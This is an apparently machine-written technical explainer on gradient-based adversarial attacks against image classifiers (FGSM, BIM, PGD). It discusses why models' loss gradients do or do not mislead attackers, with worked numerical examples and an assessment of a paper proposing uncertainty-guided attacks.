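# Adversarial attacks that add uncertainty or other signals to the model's loss

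## What is an adversarial attack, and how does the loss guide it?

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the model give a wrong answer. The most studied targets are image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture's pixel values and output one label from a fixed list. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that they could change such a network's answer with alterations too small for a person to notice. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed altered pictures, photographed the printouts with a phone, and found that a classifier still got a large share of them wrong. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) fooled a large photo classifier in one extreme case by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

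### The attacker's problem

Let x be a picture, written as a list of pixel values, and y its correct label. The model f turns x into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that satisfies two conditions:

the highest-scoring class of f(x + δ) is not y, and |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The number ε is the perturbation budget. Here it limits the largest single entry of δ, a measure called the max norm (written ℓ∞). Some attacks instead limit the Euclidean length of δ or the number of pixels that change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of defended models, uses an ε of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, which contains larger photographs in a thousand classes. Pixels usually take whole values from 0 to 255, so 8/255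 allows each one to change by up to eight levels.

The perturbation budget has to be small enough that the true label stays the same, otherwise the model's changed prediction isn't an error. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniform grey, so no classifier could be robust to such an attack.

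The attacks discussed here are untargeted, which means they accept any wrong label. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label.

### From a yes-or-no outcome to a loss

Whether the model errs is a yes-or-no matter, and that makes it a poor guide for a search. Nudge one pixel and, nearly always, the prediction stays as it was, so the outcome gives no hint of which nudge was the better one. Attackers therefore maximise something smooth in its place, usually the loss that training minimised. (The literature calls this stand-in a "surrogate loss". It has nothing to do with the surrogate models described further on.)

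For classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy. The network's raw scores z(1), …, z(K) for K classes first become probabilities through the softmax function, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class:

p(y) = exp(z(y)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)), L(x, y) = −log p(y).

A model that gives the right class a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11; at 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it out as

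∇ₓL = −(1 − p(y)) ∇ₓz(y) + Σ p(i) ∇ₓz(i), summed over the wrong classes i.

Moving along this gradient lowers the correct class's score and raises each other class's score in proportion to the probability the model already gives it. If the model is almost certain of the right answer, every coefficient in the formula is close to zero, and the computer may round the whole gradient to exactly zero, which leaves the attacker with no direction to follow.

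*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) emphasises a second gap between the loss and the attacker's real aim. Cross-entropy works for training because it is, up to a constant factor, an upper bound on the error, so lowering it forces the error down. But an attacker raises the bound, and the error need not rise with it. In a numerical version of the paper's example, there are ten classes, the first of them correct, and two perturbations within the budget. One leaves the model with probabilities of 0.11 for the correct class, 0.09 for the second and 0.10 for each of the rest. The other produces 0.49 for the correct class, 0.51 for the second and zero elsewhere. The first perturbation has the higher loss, 2.21 against 0.71, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks it, even though only the second perturbation makes the model misclassify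 the input.

How much this matters depends on the number of classes. With ten classes, a loss above log 10 (about 2.30) guarantees an error, because some wrong class must then have a higher probability than the right one. A loss below log 2 (about 0.69) rules out an error. Between those values, the loss doesn't determine whether the model is wrong. With a thousand classes, the upper limit rises to 6.9, which makes this range much wider. To fix the problem, Robey and colleagues maximise the gap between a wrong class's score and the right one's, which is a form of margin loss.

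### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the cheapest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Close to x, the loss is roughly a linear function of the perturbation: L(x) plus the sum of each gradient entry times the matching entry of δ. The max norm limits each pixel separately. So the best choice, if the linear picture holds, is to spend the full ε on every pixel, upwards where the gradient entry is positive and downwards where it is negative:

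x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The size of a gradient entry plays no part, only its sign, and the whole attack costs one gradient computation.

A linear classifier with four inputs shows the arithmetic. Suppose its score is 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 4x₄, and it predicts class A when the score is positive and class B otherwise. The logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−score)) turns the score into a probability for A. The input (0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2) belongs to class A and has a score of 1.8 − 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.9, so the model is right, with probability 0.71 and loss 0.34. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − 0.71) times the weights. With ε = 0.1, FGSM does this:

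| Input | Value | Weight | Loss gradient | Step | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 3 | −0.87 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 0.3 | −2 | +0.58 | +0.1 | 0.4 |
| x₃ | 0.5 | 1 | −0.29 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| x₄ | 0.2 | −4 | +1.16 | +0.1 | 0.3 |

The new score is 1.5 − 0.8 + 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.1. The probability of A has dropped to 0.48, the loss has risen to 0.74, and the model now predicts B. Of the sixteen ways to move all four inputs by exactly 0.1, only this one changes the prediction; the next best leaves the score at +0.1. For a linear model, the FGSM step always lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × 10 = 1. With a budget of 0.08, the score would have fallen only to 0.1, and no other perturbation of that size could have lowered it further, because the FGSM step is optimal for such a model.

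An attack on four inputs has to change each one by a fairly large amount. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and Goodfellow and colleagues' central observation is that small changes across many inputs add up. If the average absolute weight is m and there are n inputs, a linear model's score can move by εmn while no input changes by more than ε. They trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of digits. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% after an FGSM step with ε = 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. For a deep network, this linear analysis is only an approximation, but it was good enough for the same step to fool one of their MNIST networks on 89.4% of images.

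### Many small steps: BIM and PGD

The gradient at x describes the loss near x, and at the far end of a full-sized step it may point somewhere else. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took small steps and recomputed the gradient after each. In their basic iterative method (BIM), α is the step size and

x₀ = x, xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

Clip keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid range. With ε at 8 levels, a pixel that started at 100 stays between 92 and 108, and one that started at 3 stays between 0 and 11. For this ε, Kurakin and colleagues took ten steps of one level each, two more than a pixel needs to reach the limit. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, BIM fooled the classifier more often than FGSM did when ε was below 48 levels. Kurakin and colleagues also warn that none of these methods guarantees that the classifier will get a given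 image wrong.

An iterative attack needs a stopping rule, and two are common. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) calls the attack BIM-A if it stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image, and BIM-B if it runs for a fixed number of steps, well past that point. On CIFAR-10, the model classified just 0.57% of the attacked images correctly under either version, but the average Euclidean length of the perturbation was 0.48 for BIM-A and 2.14 for BIM-B. BIM-A stops just across the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the predicted class changes, while BIM-B continues until the model's confidence in its wrong answer is usually much higher. BIM-A counts as successful if the prediction is wrong at any step, whereas BIM-B requires the final prediction to be wrong.

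*Exploiting Epistemic Uncertainty of the Deep Learning Models to Generate Adversarial Samples* (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2021) builds its uncertainty-based attacks on these two versions. Its printed formula for BIM adds each step to the original picture, so the steps would never accumulate, but its pseudocode uses the standard rule.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form Mądry and colleagues made standard, uses the same update as BIM but first adds random noise to the picture, uniform between −ε and +ε at each pixel. The attacker then increases the loss step by step from there. After each step, PGD projects the picture onto the nearest point within the budget. Under the max norm, this projection is the same as BIM's clipping, although Tuna and colleagues list it as a difference. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a widely used software library, treats BIM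 as PGD under the max norm without the random start. The random start lets the attacker run PGD from, say, twenty different points, and the attack succeeds if any one of the runs does.

Running an attack for more steps or from more starts can strengthen it without changing the method. Mądry and colleagues tested this on networks hardened by adversarial training, which means training on attacked pictures. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Under attacks with a budget of 8 levels, its accuracy fell to 56.1% for FGSM, 50.0% for seven steps of PGD and 45.8% for twenty. On MNIST, going from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and twenty starts lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%. Anyone proposing a better attack therefore has to account for the number of gradients it computes per picture, since a method that computes more may do better for that reason alone.

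Step size also affects an attack's strength. Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss levels off after a few iterations at most fixed step sizes, so the number of iterations is a poor measure of that strength. Their variant, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps and halves them whenever progress stalls. With cross-entropy as the loss, it beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 defended models.

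### What the attacker can see

All these attacks need ∇ₓL, and the attacker must have the model's architecture and parameters to compute it. This is called the white-box setting. Carlini and Wagner defend it as a conservative assumption, partly because an attacker without that access can train a surrogate model, attack it, and submit the resulting picture to the real target. This works because perturbations often transfer, meaning that a picture made to fool one network also fools another.

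Transferred attacks are much weaker, however, and how much weaker depends on the surrogate. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their hardened CIFAR-10 network directly with seven steps of PGD, it classified 50.0% of images correctly. Its accuracy was 64.2% against perturbations made on a separately trained copy that was hardened in the same way. Against perturbations made on a copy trained only on ordinary images, its accuracy was 86.0%, barely below its clean accuracy.

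### Two ways to keep score

Papers on attacks usually report an attack success rate and papers on defences a robust accuracy, and the two have different denominators. The success rate is the share of attacked images that the model misclassifies. Tuna and colleagues, like Feinman and colleagues, attack only images that the model first classified correctly, reasoning that there is no need to attack an image it already gets wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, so mistakes the model makes without an attack also lower it.

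Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 test images and an attack turns 720 of those 900 into errors. The success rate is 720/900, or 80%, and the robust accuracy is 180/1,000, or 18%. In general, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the success rate. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy for the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard at 8/255, so the benchmark's standard set of attacks succeeds on about one in five of the images the model gets right without an attack. Success rates against undefended models are often so high that a new attack has little room to show an advantage.

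Robust accuracy is strictly defined over every perturbation within the budget, and nobody can check them all. As Croce and colleagues explain, an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since an image may survive only because the attack was too weak. A stronger attack brings the bound closer to the true value.

### Can anything but the loss do better?

A loss-only attack, which follows the gradient of a single classification loss, can miss adversarial examples that exist within the perturbation budget. In *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020) explain that the first gradient may point towards a wrong class whose region lies outside the budget, while another wrong class lies within it in a different direction. Random restarts help but require more computation.

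Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would reach significantly higher maxima. The conjecture is about how high the loss can go, and as Robey and colleagues' example shows, the input with the highest loss is not always misclassified. It also doesn't cover attacks that follow the gradient of something else, such as those of Tuna and colleagues. They argue that a trained model only approximates the ideal classifier, so an attacker who relies on its loss alone inherits its flaws, and that an auxiliary signal, in their case the model's own uncertainty, can correct the attack's direction.

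Such a claim needs careful testing. *AttackBench* (2024) compared 102 attacks on the same models and data with equal computation. It found five programming errors in published attack code, and different implementations of the same attack gave inconsistent results. The question is then whether a quantity other than the loss can lead an attacker to a stronger perturbation with the same budget ε and the same amount of computation.

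## Why does a trained model only approximate its target function, and what does that do to its gradients?

Tuna and colleagues start from the widely accepted premise that a trained network only approximates the ideal classifier. Learning theory divides the error into parts and bounds each one. It measures these parts by the model's average loss on inputs like the training data, but an attacker follows the gradient of the loss, often in directions in which the training images hardly vary. A model can therefore have a low average loss even if its gradients are quite different from those of its target function.

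### Three sources of error

Suppose a fixed source produces inputs with their labels, and let E stand for a function's average loss over everything the source can produce. In this theory the target function t is the function with the lowest E. Training can't search for t directly. It searches a family of functions, such as all the settings of one network's weights, it has a finite set of examples in place of the whole source, and it stops after a finite number of steps. Let g be the best function in the family, h the one with the lowest average loss on the examples, and f the model that training returns. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, write the excess loss of the trained model as

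E(f) − E(t) = [E(g) − E(t)] + [E(h) − E(g)] + [E(f) − E(h)].

The brackets are, in order, the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error.

A one-parameter model can show all three errors. Let the target be x² for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, let the loss be the squared difference, and let the model represent only lines of the form ax. The best line has a = 0.75 and an average loss of 0.0125, which is all approximation error. Suppose there is a single training example, x = 1 with the value 1. The line with a = 1 fits it perfectly but has an average loss of 0.0333, so estimation error adds 0.0208. If training starts at a = 0 and stops at a = 0.4, the average loss is 0.0533, and the last 0.0200 is optimisation error. If training had instead continued to a = 0.9, the average loss would have been 0.0200. This is lower than the loss at a = 1, so the optimisation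 error would have been negative, which is why stopping early sometimes helps.

A larger family of functions has a smaller approximation error but usually a larger estimation error, which more examples reduce. Optimisation error is harder to bound. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a network's training loss is generally not convex in its weights, so gradient descent may stop far from the best point. Many analyses assume that training finds the minimum.

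Even when training brings the loss close to its minimum, the decision boundary may still be in a poor place. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a network of two neurons trained on two points, at −1 and +1, with opposite labels. The most robust boundary is at 0, as far as possible from both points. Gradient descent converges to this boundary from every starting point outside a set of probability zero, but the remaining distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(number of steps). Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, from a thousand to a million and then to a trillion. Between a thousand and a million steps, the training loss falls about a thousandfold, as the paper's update rules imply, but the boundary is still closer to one of the training points than it needs to be.

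### Universal approximation

Tuna and colleagues use a two-part version of this scheme, with names that are easy to confuse with the terms above. They use "approximation uncertainty" for the gap between the learned model and the best function in the family. This covers estimation error and any optimisation error, which they don't name separately. Their "model uncertainty" is the approximation error, the gap between the best function in the family and the target. They ignore this second gap on the grounds that deep networks form a huge family and that, by the universal approximation theorem, some neural network can approximate any target function, so the best network may be taken to equal the target.

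The theorem is weaker than this use of it suggests. It shows that for any continuous function on a bounded region, some network comes within any chosen distance of the function. It doesn't limit the size of that network or imply that training on a finite set of examples will find it. Jiao and colleagues describe the classical results as qualitative for this reason and turn to later work for approximation rates. For functions with s bounded derivatives and d inputs, one well-known construction has an error that shrinks like the number of parameters to the power −s/d. With two derivatives and ten inputs, halving the error takes 32 times as many parameters. With two derivatives and the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 picture, it takes 2¹⁵³⁶ times as many. Some narrower classes of functions avoid this growth, and natural pictures occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, so real networks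 need far fewer parameters. The evidence for this comes from their test accuracy, and the theorem adds little to it.

Ignoring the approximation error may not do much harm on ordinary images. But the theorem doesn't guarantee accurate gradients, because a network's values can be close to the target function's everywhere while its slopes are very different.

### Close values, wrong slopes

Take the target function x and the model x + 0.01·sin(1000x). Their values never differ by more than 0.01. The target's slope is 1 everywhere, but the model's slope is 1 + 10·cos(1000x), which runs from −9 to 11 and has the wrong sign on about 47% of inputs. The ripple is tiny but very fast, with a full cycle every 0.006, and differentiation multiplies its height by its frequency. (An attacker who reads this gradient still gets the model's own slope exactly, so whether such errors hinder an attack is a separate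 matter.)

A ripple of height a and frequency k has a value error of a, a slope error of ak and a curvature error of ak². The slope error is therefore the square root of the other two multiplied together. For a = 0.01 and k = 1,000, that is √(0.01 × 10,000) = 10. *NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks* (2026) tested this rule on networks fitted to 120 equations from physics. The measured errors followed it closely across three kinds of model and more than nine orders of magnitude of gradient error. Fitting the values better improves the gradient only if the curvature error doesn't grow enough to cancel the gain, but networks trained with Adam, a standard optimiser, were more than 10% too curved on 25 of the 120 equations, in the worst case by a factor of 3.3.

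Engineers who optimise designs with learned models have the same problem. In *Bi-fidelity Design of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems Under Uncertainty Using Neural Networks* (2026), a network learns a correction to a simplified mechanical model, and the designer follows the gradient of the predicted response. The paper proves that the error in this gradient includes a separate term for the error in the network's derivative, so accurate predictions don't guarantee an accurate gradient.

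A network can learn the slopes of its target function if the training loss includes them. The Deep Ritz method, one of two running examples in Jiao and colleagues' review, solves certain differential equations by minimising an energy that contains the network's gradient, and its error bounds cover slopes as well as values. The cross-entropy loss used to train classifiers depends only on the scores at the training images, so two networks with the same scores there have the same loss even if their slopes differ.

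### Directions that training leaves alone

With enough closely spaced examples, the function's values would eventually determine its slope in the region among them. But more data of the same kind doesn't help determine the slope in directions in which the examples don't vary.

Suppose a linear classifier has 101 inputs, each of which can be positive or negative. The first input determines the class, and the other hundred are zero in every training example. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to a weight is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score, multiplied by that weight's input. This product is always zero for the hundred unused inputs, so training leaves their weights at their random initial values. Suppose the useful weight is 1 and each unused weight is +0.1 or −0.1. An input with x₁ = 0.9 and zeros elsewhere then scores 0.9, well on the correct side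 of zero.

An attacker with ε = 0.1 leaves x₁, the only input relevant to the class, unchanged and moves each unused input by 0.1 against the sign of its weight. Each move lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so a hundred of them lower it by 1, to −0.1, and the prediction changes. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the score by only about 0.1, because moves with random signs mostly cancel. Tests on ordinary data would not reveal the weakness, because the unused inputs are zero there too.

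The effect grows with the number of unused inputs, even though models with more inputs commonly start training with smaller weights. If the starting weights have size 1/√n for n unused inputs, the attacker can move the score by ε√n. With ε = 0.1, that is 1 for a hundred unused inputs and 10 for ten thousand.

The example is simpler than most image classifiers, which are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. A corner pixel that is always black leaves no weight untrained in such a network, because the same weights also process the rest of the picture. The directions that training leaves alone would have to be patterns that appear nowhere in any training picture.

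### What the theory shows for networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that the same thing happens in a non-linear network with d inputs and one hidden layer of m neurons. Each neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise (the ReLU function). Training adjusts the hidden layer by gradient descent, while the output weights stay fixed. All the training data lie in a flat subspace, which leaves ℓ of the d directions unused. As in the linear example, training doesn't change the part of each neuron's weights that points in the unused directions.

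What remains of the starting weights is enough to produce a large gradient. For any input in the subspace that activates k of the m neurons, the part of the network's gradient in the unused directions has a length of at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

with probability at least 1 − exp(−ℓ/16) over the random start. If half the neurons are active and half the directions are unused, that is 0.35, whatever the size of the network. Compare this with the scale of the inputs. If each input value is around 1, an input with d = 3,072 has a length of about 55. The output for the training points nearest the boundary grows only like a power of log d, because the gradient of the training loss fades away once the network is confident. An output that small, together with a slope of 0.35, points to a change of prediction within a distance much shorter than 55.

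A steep slope at one point doesn't guarantee that a small perturbation will change the prediction, so Melamed and colleagues proved separately that one can. They constructed a single direction, orthogonal to all the data, along which a small perturbation flips the prediction for any given input in the subspace with high probability. This direction is the sum of the neurons' leftover weights, with signs chosen to favour the wrong class. They used it instead of the gradient, which includes only the neurons active at that input, because they couldn't guarantee that inactive neurons would stay inactive along the gradient. The proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which allows no more than eight hidden neurons for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 picture. They regard this requirement as a limitation of their technique, and their bound on the gradient doesn't depend on it.

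Shrinking the leftover weights helps, as it should if they are the cause. Cutting the standard deviation of the starting weights from 1/√d to about 1/d reduces the off-data gradient to 1/√d or less. Weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a factor slightly below 1 at each step, works more slowly. Nothing in the data pushes the unused weights back up, so with a factor of 0.999 they fall to a tenth of their starting size in about 2,300 steps. In an experiment with a three-layer network on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights made the network harder to attack, both through the unused directions and overall. They had almost no effect on attacks confined to the subspace of the data, so leftover weights can't fully explain adversarial examples.

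In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) also analysed two-layer ReLU networks. They proved that a larger gap between the number of input dimensions and the true dimension of the data does not affect accuracy on ordinary data, but makes the network more vulnerable to perturbations that move inputs outside the region where the data lie. The three-part decomposition of error cannot measure this weakness because it averages the loss over inputs inside that region.

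### How far this carries over to real networks

Real pictures don't lie exactly in a flat subspace. In CIFAR-10, Melamed and colleagues found that 216 of the 3,072 principal directions carry 95% of the variance. The other 2,856 carry the remaining 5%, so the weights in those directions still receive some training. Pictures are also more likely to lie near a curved surface than a flat one, and Melamed and colleagues leave the question open for curved surfaces.

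*How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) proved that one can alter a language model's gradients in directions that leave the data without changing the model's outputs on the data. Others had shown the same for classifiers in 2020. The paper adds that ordinary training doesn't make these off-data gradients arbitrary, because regularisation and the limits of what the network can represent both shape them. Two networks trained in the same way might therefore share some of their off-data gradient, even though the training examples don't constrain it.

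The remedy may not carry over either. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) examines a different cause of vulnerability. A network may represent more features than it has internal dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one disturbs others. In the paper's experiments, vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 with more weight decay used fewer dimensions, and their features overlapped more. Deliberately narrowing the network also increased the overlap. The paper concludes that ordinary regularisation can make a network more vulnerable. Weight decay may thus remove leftover weights in the input layer while increasing the overlap between features in deeper layers, and which effect is larger probably depends on the network.

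In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all inputs that an image classifier confidently assigns to a class such as "cat". In 18 networks of varying robustness, they found that these sets have orders of magnitude more dimensions than the corresponding human concepts. Much of the "cat" set looks like noise to a person, and the set is so large that every picture is close to some part of it. We would expect this if training determines a network's predictions only near real pictures.

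*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compared image classifiers on the same pictures at different resolutions. On one dataset, the average squared change needed to alter the prediction was about fifteen times smaller at a resolution of 400 than at 64. The paper does not establish whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry itself, the structure of real data or some property of neural networks.

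### Features, not bugs

The explanations so far assume that the model departs from its target along adversarial directions because it had too little data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the model has learned many of these directions correctly.

A feature here is any function of the input, such as how furry a picture is. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still correlates with the label after the worst perturbation within the attacker's budget. Suppose pictures of frogs tend to contain a faint texture two brightness levels strong. The texture helps the network recognise frogs, but an attacker with a budget of eight levels can erase it and paint in the texture of another class. Training rewards only accuracy, so the network uses the texture if it can.

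To test this, Ilyas and colleagues chose a random new class for every CIFAR-10 training picture, perturbed the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the labels look wrong throughout the resulting set, with a dog labelled as a ship, for example. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. It scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data.

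The second network learned about real ships and cats from the perturbations, so they must have exploited more than accidents of the first network. A stricter experiment replaces the random choice of label with a fixed rule, so that all dogs, for example, are labeled as ships. A network that relied on the visible content of these pictures would do worse than guessing, because that content consistently points to the wrong answer. The network still scored 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes, the scores were 87.9% for random labels and 64.4% for the fixed rule. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments and got 62.0% for random labels and 33.4% for the fixed rule.

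On this account, a model can be vulnerable without any of the three errors. Ilyas and colleagues illustrate this with two classes drawn from overlapping bell-shaped distributions, for which the ideal classifier is known exactly. Here is a numerical version, in which one input averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The most accurate classifier is right 98.7% of the time. It gives the inputs weights of 1 and 40, because the fainter signal is more reliable. A typical member of the positive class scores 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. An attacker who can change each input by 0.2 can lower that score by 0.2 × 41 = 8.2, to −3.2, so the classifier assigns it to the wrong class. A classifier that ignored the faint input would withstand the attack on this example, but it would be right on only 84.1% of ordinary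 inputs.

The example also shows that "target function" can mean two things. In the theory of error, it is the function with the lowest average loss on the data. The vulnerable classifier in the example is exactly that function, so more data or training wouldn't improve it. For someone attacking an image classifier, the target is the label a person would give, which doesn't change when a faint texture does. Where Ilyas and colleagues are right, the model's gradient is accurate with respect to the data and wrong only by the human standard, which greatly weakens the argument that loss-based attacks inherit the flaws of an undertrained model.

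Ilyas and colleagues concede in a footnote that adversarial examples may have other causes too. One can test the two accounts by applying a perturbation made for one network to another with a different random start. The perturbation should do little to the second network if it exploits leftover weights, which come from the first network's random start, but it should still have an effect if it changes useful features, which come from the data.

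Crawford and colleagues measured this by attacking a network with 100 steps of PGD, aiming at a chosen wrong class, and then showing the successful pictures to four networks of the same design trained from different random starts. They called a picture an "adversarial bug" if the four networks' average output barely moved, which in the figures below means by less than a tenth of the usual difference between two real pictures from the classes concerned. They did the same for a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method that favours weights around which the training loss is flat.

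| Budget ε | Bugs, ordinary network | Bugs, network trained with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

At the smallest budget, most successful perturbations are bugs, but at 8/255, the standard budget for CIFAR-10, almost none are. Bugs persist at larger budgets in an adversarially trained network, making up 36.6% of successful perturbations at 8/255 and 3.5% at 32/255. Crawford and colleagues also found that the loss is sharply curved around bugs, but about as smooth around other adversarial pictures as around natural ones. This fits the square-root rule, under which a model with accurate values can have badly wrong slopes only where its curvature is also wrong.

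These figures describe the perturbations that PGD finds, which may not be the only ones possible. Crawford and colleagues used a method that Preetum Nakkiran had proposed in 2019, adding a second term to the attack's loss that rewards perturbations for leaving the other networks' predictions unchanged. With a budget of 16/255, the combined attack still reached its chosen wrong class on 98.1% of pictures. Random crops, rotations and colour changes returned 85.7% of these pictures to their original label, against 4.5% for ordinary PGD. Networks trained on relabelled pictures of this kind scored 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with the fixed rule, which is about chance. So bugs are plentiful even at large budgets, but following the gradient of the loss without the second term seldom finds them.

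## Does the model's error mislead an attacker who can read its gradients?

Tuna and colleagues argue that the model's approximation error makes any method that relies only on the trained model less effective. They claim that epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to limited knowledge of the right model, has a "correcting effect", so an attacker who follows it along with the loss reaches inputs with a higher loss. As a separate reason, they say that a network's loss has many local peaks, and an attacker who climbs in small steps may stop on a low one.

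Local peaks would be a problem even if the model matched its target function exactly. The uncertainty is supposed to correct for the model's approximation error, so that part of the argument needs a separate test.

### Four gaps

Between the ideal classifier and a wrong answer from the real one, there are four gaps that might throw an attacker off course.

| Gap between | Cause | Effect on a white-box attacker who follows the loss |
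|---|---|---|
| Learned model and target function | Limited data, imperfect training, fragile features | Creates the weakness and hides nothing |
| Loss and misclassification | The loss can rise while the prediction stays the same | Can defeat the attack |
| Local gradient and best point in the budget | The loss surface is curved, flat or rough | Can defeat the attack |
| Surrogate model and real target | The attacker can't read the target's parameters | Doesn't arise |

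A white-box attacker knows both the model f and the correct label y, and needs only a wrong answer from f. The target function matters only because it supplies y, and its gradient wouldn't help, because no perturbation within the budget changes y. The attacker wants to know how f behaves, including where it is wrong, and the gradient of f describes that near the current input. For example, the earlier model x + 0.01·sin(1000x) has a slope of −9 at some points where the target's slope is 1. Raising x slightly at such a point lowers the output that the attacker is trying to change.

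The uncertainty that Tuna and colleagues propose as a remedy also comes from the trained model. They measure it by Monte Carlo dropout, running the same network many times with random units switched off and taking the spread of its outputs. If every method that relies only on the trained model inherits its flaws, this one does too.

They expect the model is likely to be wrong where its uncertainty is high. To illustrate this, they trained a small network on points from the line y = −x + 1 within a limited interval. Both the uncertainty and the error were high where training points were lacking. But an attacker needs to know the direction of the error, and uncertainty may not show that.

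### The unused inputs again

In the linear classifier with 101 inputs, the hundred stray weights of +0.1 or −0.1 are an error in the model, and the loss gradient already contains every one of them. With a useful weight of 1 and an input of 0.9 followed by zeros, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.71, so the gradient of the loss is −0.29 times the weights. At each unused input, the gradient is about −0.029 or +0.029, with the sign that the attacker needs. An FGSM step with ε = 0.1 on all the inputs lowers the score from 0.9 to −0.2, which changes the prediction.

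Now suppose that someone trains many such classifiers. The useful weight is 1 in all of them, but the stray weights are independent from one model to the next. The variance of their scores, and its slope along an unused input, are

V(x) = 0.01 · (x₂² + … + x₁₀₁²), ∂V/∂xᵢ = 0.02 · xᵢ.

At the clean input every unused xᵢ is zero, so the models all make the same prediction and the variance is at its minimum. Its gradient there is zero, and an attacker who follows it can't move. A random start gets the attacker moving, but the variance grows equally in both directions, so each input continues the way the noise first pushed it. Once all hundred inputs have reached ±0.1, the score has typically shifted by about 0.1, but the attacker needs a shift of 0.9. The variance correctly indicates that the models' predictions differ away from the data, but not which way this particular model errs.

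The calculation doesn't apply directly to Monte Carlo dropout, because the dropout samples all come from one network and share its stray weights. The gradient of the dropout variance may therefore contain some information about those weights. But an attacker who can compute this gradient can also compute the loss gradient, which depends on the same weights.

### The evidence from two digits

Tuna and colleagues support the correcting effect with two MNIST images. For each image, they computed the gradients of the loss and the uncertainty, then plotted the network's loss over three planes through the image. The first plane combines the loss gradient with a random direction, the second the uncertainty gradient with a random direction, and the third the two gradients.

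| | First digit | Second digit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest loss, loss gradient and random direction | 3.783 | 0.285 |
| Highest loss, uncertainty gradient and random direction | 3.713 | 0.811 |
| Highest loss, both gradients | 4.167 | 0.845 |
| Pixels where the two gradients have the same sign, out of 784 | 693 | 639 |

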